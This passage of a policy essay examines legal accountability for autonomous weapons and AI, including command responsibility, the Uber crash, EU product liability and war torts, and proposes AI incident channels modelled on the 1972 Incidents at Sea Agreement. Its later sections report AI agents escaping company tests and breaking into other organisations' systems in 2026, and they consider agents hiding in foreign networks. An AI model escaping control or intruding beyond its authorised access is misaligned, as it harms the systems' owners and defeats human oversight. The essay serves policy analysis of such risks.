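Matthias's premise about prediction also doesn't rule out blame, because tests can show how often a system will make mistakes. If a classifier gets 2% of vehicles wrong in tests, a commander can expect about 20 errors in every 1,000 vehicles, though nobody can say which ones. A commander who sends that classifier to hunt along a road full of farm traffic has chosen to take that risk, even without knowing who will be harmed. The supplier is to blame if it hid the error rate, and whoever approved the weapon is to blame if nobody measured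 it.

The duty therefore applies to the decision to deploy and continues afterwards. A 2% error rate measured in a desert is weak evidence of how a drone will perform in a city, so a commander who moves the drone there needs new tests or a good reason to do without them.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by spreading responsibility through the chain of command. This fits how armies work, since one officer buys the weapon, another writes the rules for its use and a third launches it. However, each may end up with a share too small to matter. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, instead propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance. Bereaved families would then at least know who had accepted responsibility. But agreeing to take the blame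 is different from deserving it, and a general who signed for 10,000 drones could hardly know what most of them were doing.

These replies close most of the gap, except when people measured a low risk and took sensible precautions, but a farmer died anyway. Perhaps nobody deserves punishment for that, but his family has lost him and perhaps its income, and compensation doesn't have to depend on finding someone to blame.

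### Command responsibility and the state

War crimes require wilful conduct, which usually means intent or recklessness. Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that this already covers a programmer who designs a weapon to commit a war crime, and an officer who recklessly deploys a weapon in a city when it cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The harder case she raises is a weapon that kills a whole village when nobody intended this or acted recklessly.

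Command responsibility extends criminal liability to superiors who took no part in a crime. A commander is liable if she had effective control over a subordinate, knew or had reason to know of his crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. For example, a colonel who hears that a platoon under her control is shooting prisoners and does nothing can be guilty even if she didn't order the shootings.

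Command responsibility works badly when a machine takes the subordinate's place. A machine has no intentions, so it commits no crime for the commander to prevent. She cannot punish it, and she may be unable to stop it if it reacts faster than she does. The doctrine's knowledge requirement is also hard to apply. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a commander had "reason to know" only after receiving information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. It is unclear whether one drone's mistake would put every commander who uses the same model on notice.

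Incident reporting could help with this last problem. A commander who had read that a model mislabels buses would find it hard to claim ignorance after it destroyed one. But if commanders were liable only for what they knew, and not for what they should have known, they would have a reason not to read the reports.

Most proposals to adapt command responsibility amount to punishing negligence, according to Crootof. Geoffrey Corn's "procurement responsibility", for example, would make the officials who buy a weapon answer for foreseeable failures of its legal review. Punishing negligence has a precedent from 1921, when a court in Leipzig convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on an order to kill that his superior had not given. Crootof is wary of this approach because she thinks criminal law should deal with moral wrongs and tort law, the civil law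 of injuries, with accidents.

Under the law of state responsibility, a state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is guilty. It must make full reparation for violations attributable to it, which can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation or acknowledging the breach. Crootof argues that the acts of any autonomous weapon a state fields are attributable to that state, whether one thinks of the weapon as equipment or as a soldier. But Lawfare's *The Case for War Torts* points out that individual victims have no right to compensation under these rules. They depend on their government to bring a claim, and nobody is liable for harm from a lawful attack.

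In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had misread its data under stress. The Navy never publicly punished anyone, but after Iran sued in the International Court of Justice, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault.

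### A civilian version for managers

The closest civilian equivalent of command responsibility would be liability for managers who deploy a system that their staff cannot supervise. Suppose a hospital executive introduces software that ranks emergency patients, learns that nurses have eight seconds to check each score, and then cuts the number of nurses. A prosecutor would have to show that the executive controlled the deployment, knew or should have known that supervision had failed, and neither fixed the problem nor suspended the software. The offence would be the executive's own failure to act, so it would not matter that software cannot commit crimes.

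American food law already has a similar rule. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rodents in a warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the violation, because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct it. He was fined only $250, and a court would probably want stronger proof of fault before sending an executive to prison.

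Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable for subordinates' crimes that she should have known about, while a civilian superior must have known about them or consciously disregarded clear information. Legislators creating an offence for managers would have to choose between these standards. The stricter military standard makes more sense for a manager who sets staffing and can ask for error rates at any time.

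Managers could try to avoid the offence by appointing a junior "AI officer" to sign the approvals. A workable law would therefore have to target whoever controls the budget and can stop the deployment, whatever their title. The AI Act has no such offence, and its fines fall mainly on companies.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not identify her as a pedestrian, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). At about 40 miles an hour, it was then roughly 100 metres away from her. Uber had switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car, and the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone.

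The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, voted 3–0 that the probable cause of the 2018 Uber collision was the driver's failure to monitor the road, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports. The NTSB listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of drivers, and lack of adequate measures against the complacency that automation causes. Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one some months before the collision. The board's chairman called the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

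An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The company had reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, faced a charge of negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

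Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, calls the board's ranking of causes surprising. The board accepted research showing that even short periods of monitoring a highly automated vehicle make people less vigilant and slower to respond. Yet it named the inattentive driver as the probable cause and the company that had designed her job as a contributor.

Vasquez was at fault, because an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But Uber knew, or should have known, that some drivers would stop paying attention, and it could have kept a second person in the car or checked on the drivers more often. Under a law like the one for hospital executives above, prosecutors could at least have asked which manager made those decisions and what that manager knew.

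Madeleine Clare Elish's term for what happened to Vasquez is "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a control panel light showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, not whether it had closed, and the operators took much of the blame for misunderstanding the light.

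Elish's idea allows that operators can be at fault, and that they are not always blamed. Central Command, for example, found that the Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado had followed their procedures. But rules that require human oversight create a named overseer who is easy to blame, so an employer that appoints one should have to show that the overseer could do the job.

### Weapons review and conformity assessment

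What a commander or manager should have known depends partly on the checks done before deployment. The main legal checks are the weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which tests a weapon against international law, and the AI Act's conformity assessment, which tests a product against the Act's requirements.

| | Weapons review | Conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | During study, development, acquisition or adoption | Before the system goes on the market or into service |
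| Assessor | The state that wants the weapon | Usually the provider; an outside body for some biometric systems and many regulated products |
| Publicity | No duty to publish anything | A signed declaration and, for most listed uses, an entry in an EU database; police and border entries are not public |
| After a change | Article 36 has no express rule; some states require a new review | A new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned and assessed the change in advance |

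In both checks, the body that decides whether a system passes usually wants it to pass. The civilian check leaves more evidence, because the provider must keep technical documentation that an authority can demand. Only a minority of the Protocol's more than 170 parties are known to have any procedure for weapons reviews.

The AI Act's rule on changes would be worth copying in weapons reviews. A targeting model may receive an update every month, and a review of the original version is of little use for judging the twelfth. States could agree in advance which changes a review covers and require a new review for any others, as the Pentagon's directive already does for some autonomous weapons. Civilian regulators could adopt the weapons-review practice of starting early, because changing a product's basic design is expensive by the time a provider assesses the finished version.

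### Product liability in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive deals with much of Matthias's problem because liability does not depend on whether anyone could have predicted the particular error. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises later through an update under its control. It can still defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict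 this defence.

Proof is usually the hardest part of a case about software. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help a patient sue over a faulty diagnosis.

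The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination, so a rejected job applicant cannot use it. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped such people by making it easier to prove that someone's fault had led to an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that autumn. Fault-based claims now depend mainly on each country's law.

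Unlike the AI Act, the Product Liability Directive has no general military exclusion. In theory, someone injured by a defective European drone could sue its manufacturer. But the claimant would first have to show that an EU country's law applied to an injury in a war zone, then prove that the drone was defective, even though an army probably holds the wreckage and logs.

### Immunity in war

British courts apply a doctrine called combat immunity, under which soldiers and the government owe no duty of care for what they do in battle. For example, a gunner cannot sue for hearing damage if his sergeant fires a howitzer too early. The courts reason that soldiers should not have to think about lawsuits while under fire.

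In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court interpreted combat immunity narrowly. In one of the claims, a British tank had fired on another during the 2003 Iraq war and killed a soldier. His family argued that the ministry should have supplied equipment to help crews identify friendly vehicles. The court allowed the claim to proceed because decisions about equipment and training made far from the battlefield may fall outside the immunity. Similar reasoning could apply to a ministry that buys targeting software without testing it. However, the claimants were British soldiers' families, and a foreign civilian would face further obstacles.

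American law protects the government more broadly. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue it for negligence but excludes claims arising from combatant activities in wartime. In *Nejad v. United States* (1989), relatives of four passengers on Flight 655 sued the United States and 12 contractors, including suppliers of Aegis. Judge Tashima dismissed the case. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court held that the Act's combat exception protected both the government and its suppliers.

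Suppliers also have the government contractor defence, which comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father claimed that he died because the escape hatch opened the wrong way. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about to the government.

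This April the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) limited what contractors can claim beyond that. A Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor at a US base in Afghanistan built a bomb there and killed five people. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. Lower courts dismissed an injured soldier's lawsuit because it arose from combat. The Supreme Court revived it, six to three, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct the soldier complained about. The dissenters feared that juries would judge military decisions. Contractors are likely to reconsider their risks and prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026).

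*Hencely* concerned services, not equipment, but it makes the contractors' victory in *Koohi* look less secure. Suppose the Pentagon buys a standard image classifier and specifies only that it must recognise 95% of military vehicles. The supplier has trained it without pictures of ambulances, and a unit using it destroys an ambulance. Nobody in the government chose that defect, so *Boyle* would give the supplier little protection. The supplier would be much safer if the Pentagon had approved the training data in detail after being warned about the missing ambulances. Even without that approval, the supplier could argue that firing was the military's decision, and a court might well agree if an officer had time to check the target.

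The condition about warnings could also encourage suppliers to report problems even where no reporting law applies, because a supplier that hides a known fault risks losing its defence against lawsuits.

### War torts and their critics

In a 2016 article, Crootof proposes bringing the civilian approach to accidents into international law. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of the law of war for which a state must pay. For autonomous weapons, she wants strict liability, so victims would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. She argues that states choose and test the weapons and can afford to compensate the victims.

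Governments already make some payments of this kind voluntarily. According to Crootof, the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. She thinks states refuse to admit fault mainly because they fear moral condemnation, and that they might accept a duty to pay if it did not label them criminals.

Her proposal is weak in the case it is meant to solve. If a commander reasonably believed that the drone would attack only tanks and it hit a bus by accident, many lawyers would say that nobody had violated the law of war. There would then be no war tort, however strict the liability. A later article with the same title, *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), avoids this by making states pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks as well.

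That wider version attracts stronger objections. Haim Abraham, in *Frameworks for Accountability* (2023), argues that it follows domestic tort law too closely and blurs the line between harm the law of war permits and wrongs it forbids. He would limit the duty to breaches of the law of war. Still, his book *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that policy reasons do not justify the near-total protection states now have from such lawsuits.

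Ronen's *Avoid or compensate* examines a similar rule and warns that it would probably disrupt the law of war's balance between the parties. If an attacker had to pay for every civilian death, a defender who hid rocket launchers among apartment blocks could gain protection and also impose costs on the attacker. A rich state might also come to regard the payments as a fee for permission. The law could reduce the attacker's share when the defender had used civilians as shields, but somebody would have to investigate that while the fighting continued.

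Proof would be difficult under any version, because the state that fired the weapon holds the logs. Abraham points to a possible solution in the International Court of Justice's 2022 judgment on Uganda's conduct in Congo. The court normally expects a party to prove what it alleges, but it accepted that the burden can shift to the side better placed to establish a fact. In occupied territory, most of the burden falls on the occupier. A court that followed this approach could require a state to produce its targeting records or lose the case. Some judges criticised the majority's approach, and Abraham worries that its flexibility makes the rules unclear.

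## AI incident channels between states

Rival states have long used confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and notifications, to explain accidents to each other. Some governments and researchers now want similar arrangements for AI, including civilian AI that causes problems in another country. A nuclear-armed state that thinks a rival has attacked it needs an explanation within hours, before it decides how to respond. Court orders to produce targeting records come too late for this, usually years after the attack.

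### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely in the 1960s. They cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other, and pilots flew mock attacks. A captain could not be sure that a gun aimed at his ship was a bluff. In May 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. Under the agreement, ships in sight of each other must signal their operations and intentions by flag, sound or light, using international codes or special signals the navies have agreed on. For example, an aircraft carrier about to launch planes has to hold its course, so it signals this so that other ships keep clear.

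The agreement also bars ships from aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship to simulate an attack, launching objects towards it, or shining searchlights on its bridge. Pilots may not fly mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each side must normally give three to five days' notice of actions on the high seas that endanger ships or aircraft. The navies report collisions and other incidents to each other through naval attachés, and officers from both sides meet every year to review them.

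The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or ban surveillance, and the two sides never agreed on a minimum distance between ships. A 1973 protocol extended the ban to mock attacks on civilian ships, but did not regulate what those ships did.

Sean Lynn-Jones concluded in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that serious incidents became rarer after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. Much of the evidence consists of statements by naval officers, and relations between the two countries were also improving when they signed, so the agreement may not explain all of the decline. But it continued to work when relations worsened. Large American and Soviet fleets operated close together in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 without a serious clash, and the annual reviews continued after the Soviet invasion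 of Afghanistan.

The known failures of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement mostly involved situations it did not cover. In 1984 a Soviet submarine and the US carrier *Kitty Hawk* collided at night in the Sea of Japan, but the agreement's rules do not cover submerged submarines. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow considered its own rather than high seas.

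### Rules for machines that meet

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", with the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement as one model. It would cover military systems, especially aircraft and ships. It would aim to reduce the risk that an autonomous system accidentally escalates a confrontation, and to clarify how far a human intended what the system did.

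The second aim has no real equivalent in the 1972 agreement. When a destroyer cuts across another ship's bow, both crews know that an officer gave the order. If an uncrewed boat does the same, it could be carrying out an order, applying a rule its programmers wrote for another situation, or malfunctioning.

Suppose two navies agree that their uncrewed boats will turn away at 500 metres and show a particular light when no operator has control. A captain who sees a boat showing that light at 200 metres has good reason to suspect a fault and can call the other navy before firing. Software can also follow such a rule more consistently than an officer who is tempted to show off.

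But an opponent can also exploit a published rule. A captain who knows that the boats always turn away at 500 metres can drive them off by steering at them. Navies would probably share their rules for avoiding collisions but not their rules for opening fire, although a mistake about the rules for opening fire would be far more dangerous.

The United States and China already have some incident channels for crewed ships. They signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998 and follow a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. According to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, which relays the *South China Morning Post*, officers from both countries met in Shanghai in November 2026 to review how they had applied the code. Beijing had suspended these meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. They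 resumed only in April 2024, whereas the Soviet navy continued its reviews through worse crises.

### The channel announced in September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from company tests and broke into other organisations' systems. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

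Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and hold a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). During the visit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

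The White House document does not specify which incidents the US-China channel covers, who will run it or how it will work, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned the risks of agents behaving uncontrollably and of cyberattacks by non-state groups. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the announcement did not give a start date or specify what information each side would share.

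Outside experts have suggested what might trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

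Triolo's trigger would produce many more alerts, but it suits the purpose better. When an agent has entered a power company's network but done nothing yet, the intrusion looks like a foreign army's preparation for an attack. If the two governments spoke only after the power failed, they would miss the best time to prevent a misunderstanding.

Bessent described the channel again on 10 November, calling it a direct way for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected.

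Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but that the two sides announced no major breakthrough. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in whose account Xi said only that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. So far the specific military commitment rests on an American official's interview. None of these accounts reports that the channel has opened or that either side has used it.

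### A domestic duty to report first

A government can warn a rival only about incidents it knows of. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) describes what the American side of such a channel could look like. His proposal is for domestic law and does not deal with foreign governments. It covers frontier models after public release and has three phases.

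Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose unacceptable risks. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to attack critical infrastructure. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. If someone used the model to attack an electricity substation, that would weaken the claim, and the developer would have to report it even if the attack did not cut off power.

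In the second phase, the developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, whereas many existing civilian rules allow up to 15 days. The agency would coordinate any emergency response, for instance by warning grid operators. In the third phase, the agency would investigate the cause, with access to the developer's documents and the model. It could then order improvements from every developer with the same weakness.

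Ortega justifies each phase by comparison with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, where the worst accidents could also kill thousands of people. US nuclear plant operators must report some backup system failures even if the systems were not needed at the time. In 2024 one operator reported that a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories must report within 24 hours when certain engineered organisms escape containment, even if nobody falls ill. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear regulator placed at least two resident inspectors at every plant.

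Judging incidents against claims the company wrote in advance saves time. Under a definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the test is whether an event "could plausibly" lead to a disaster. An engineer on night duty may not know whether a strange event meets that test, but can check whether it contradicts the company's own document.

That also gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Requiring broad claims stops companies from claiming too little but brings back much of the vagueness he wanted to avoid. More seriously, his scheme starts at public release, so it would miss a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Ortega notes that developers could also write such cases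 for internal use, and a channel between states would need that extension.

### The AI Act as a model for armed forces

Romansky argues in the other direction, that rules for civilian AI can help rival armed forces trust each other. She distinguishes measures based on capabilities, such as data exchange and verification, from those based on behaviour, such as hotlines and regular talks. Capability-based measures are harder to apply to software, because a satellite can count missile silos but cannot show what a program does or how well it works. She therefore thinks exchanging information can be worthwhile even without verification.

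Romansky takes four priorities from the AI Act for international talks on military AI: putting principles into practice, focusing on risks, consulting companies and outside experts, and creating an oversight body. Diplomats have spent years on definitions, and when she wrote in May 2025, no global initiative on military AI took a risk-based approach. States could instead list what might go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad each outcome would be, and look for agreement on the worst. She cites wide support for strict rules on AI in nuclear command as a sign that this can work.

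The Act's categories would need rewriting first, because they rank dangers to people's health, safety and rights. Rival states also risk misreading each other. A program that sorts satellite images of enemy airfields may harm nobody directly, but if it misclassifies an exercise as preparations to attack, it could help to start a war.

She cites the European AI Board as a precedent for the oversight body. The new body could offer third-party audits, methods for testing models and standards for explaining their output. She does not expect it to punish anyone, and thinks a body that provides expertise and spreads norms is more likely in the short term than one that audits.

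The European AI Board is an imperfect precedent for a military AI body between the United States and China. It brings together representatives of the member states to advise and coordinate, while national authorities and the Commission enforce the AI Act. EU members also accept a common court, which the United States and China do not. A military body could still help technical staff agree on what an incident report should contain, but neither country seems likely to let it test a targeting system.

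### Where the naval comparison breaks down

| Part of the 1972 agreement | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between ships | A light or radio code for uncrewed vehicles | Software in a network has no outward sign that others can trust |
| Ban on mock attacks | Ban on AI agents probing power grids or nuclear command systems | States already spy on each other's networks and deny it |
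| Notice of dangerous exercises | Notice of risky tests | Tests reveal capabilities, and nobody plans an escape |
| Reports through naval attachés | The US-China channel | Companies may learn of an incident before governments do |
| Annual review by naval officers | The regular dialogue | No single profession runs AI in both countries |

Most collisions at sea leave two damaged ships and two crews who saw what happened. An AI incident is more like the *Kitty Hawk*'s collision with a Soviet submarine, because the danger is out of sight until the last moment. An agent could spend weeks in a foreign network before anyone noticed, and the victim might then find only stolen passwords and a network address in another country, much the same traces a human spy leaves.

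This also makes an honest explanation hard to believe. Suppose an American company's AI agent enters a Chinese grid operator's network. If Washington says it was an accident, Beijing has to consider that an attacker would say the same. Washington would be more convincing if it called before the Chinese discovered the intrusion and supplied details they could check against their own logs, such as the accounts the agent used and the time it stopped. But those details might expose a weakness that American intelligence also uses. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

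Military AI can cause confusion even when its effects are visible, because a missile looks the same from the ground whether an officer chose the target, software recommended it by mistake, or the launcher malfunctioned. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. AI had no known role in the accident. Although the two countries' armies had a hotline, India took two days to acknowledge the accident publicly, and Pakistan complained that it had received no immediate warning. A year later, after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

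For accidents with civilian AI, nuclear safety is a closer model than naval practice. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires early notification of nuclear accidents, including those at civilian plants, if a release of radioactive material could affect another country's safety. The government has this duty no matter who runs the reactor. A similar convention for AI could make a government responsible for warning other states about an accident with a private company's model, without requiring it to admit that it had attacked anyone.

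The Soviet government had a reason to disclose the Chernobyl accident because neighbouring countries could measure the radiation. A government has much less reason to report an incident involving an AI agent if it thinks nobody has noticed the agent or can trace it. Shared technical work on detecting and tracing such agents might therefore encourage governments to use the channel more than a longer list of reportable incidents would, but it would also help each country detect its rival's espionage.
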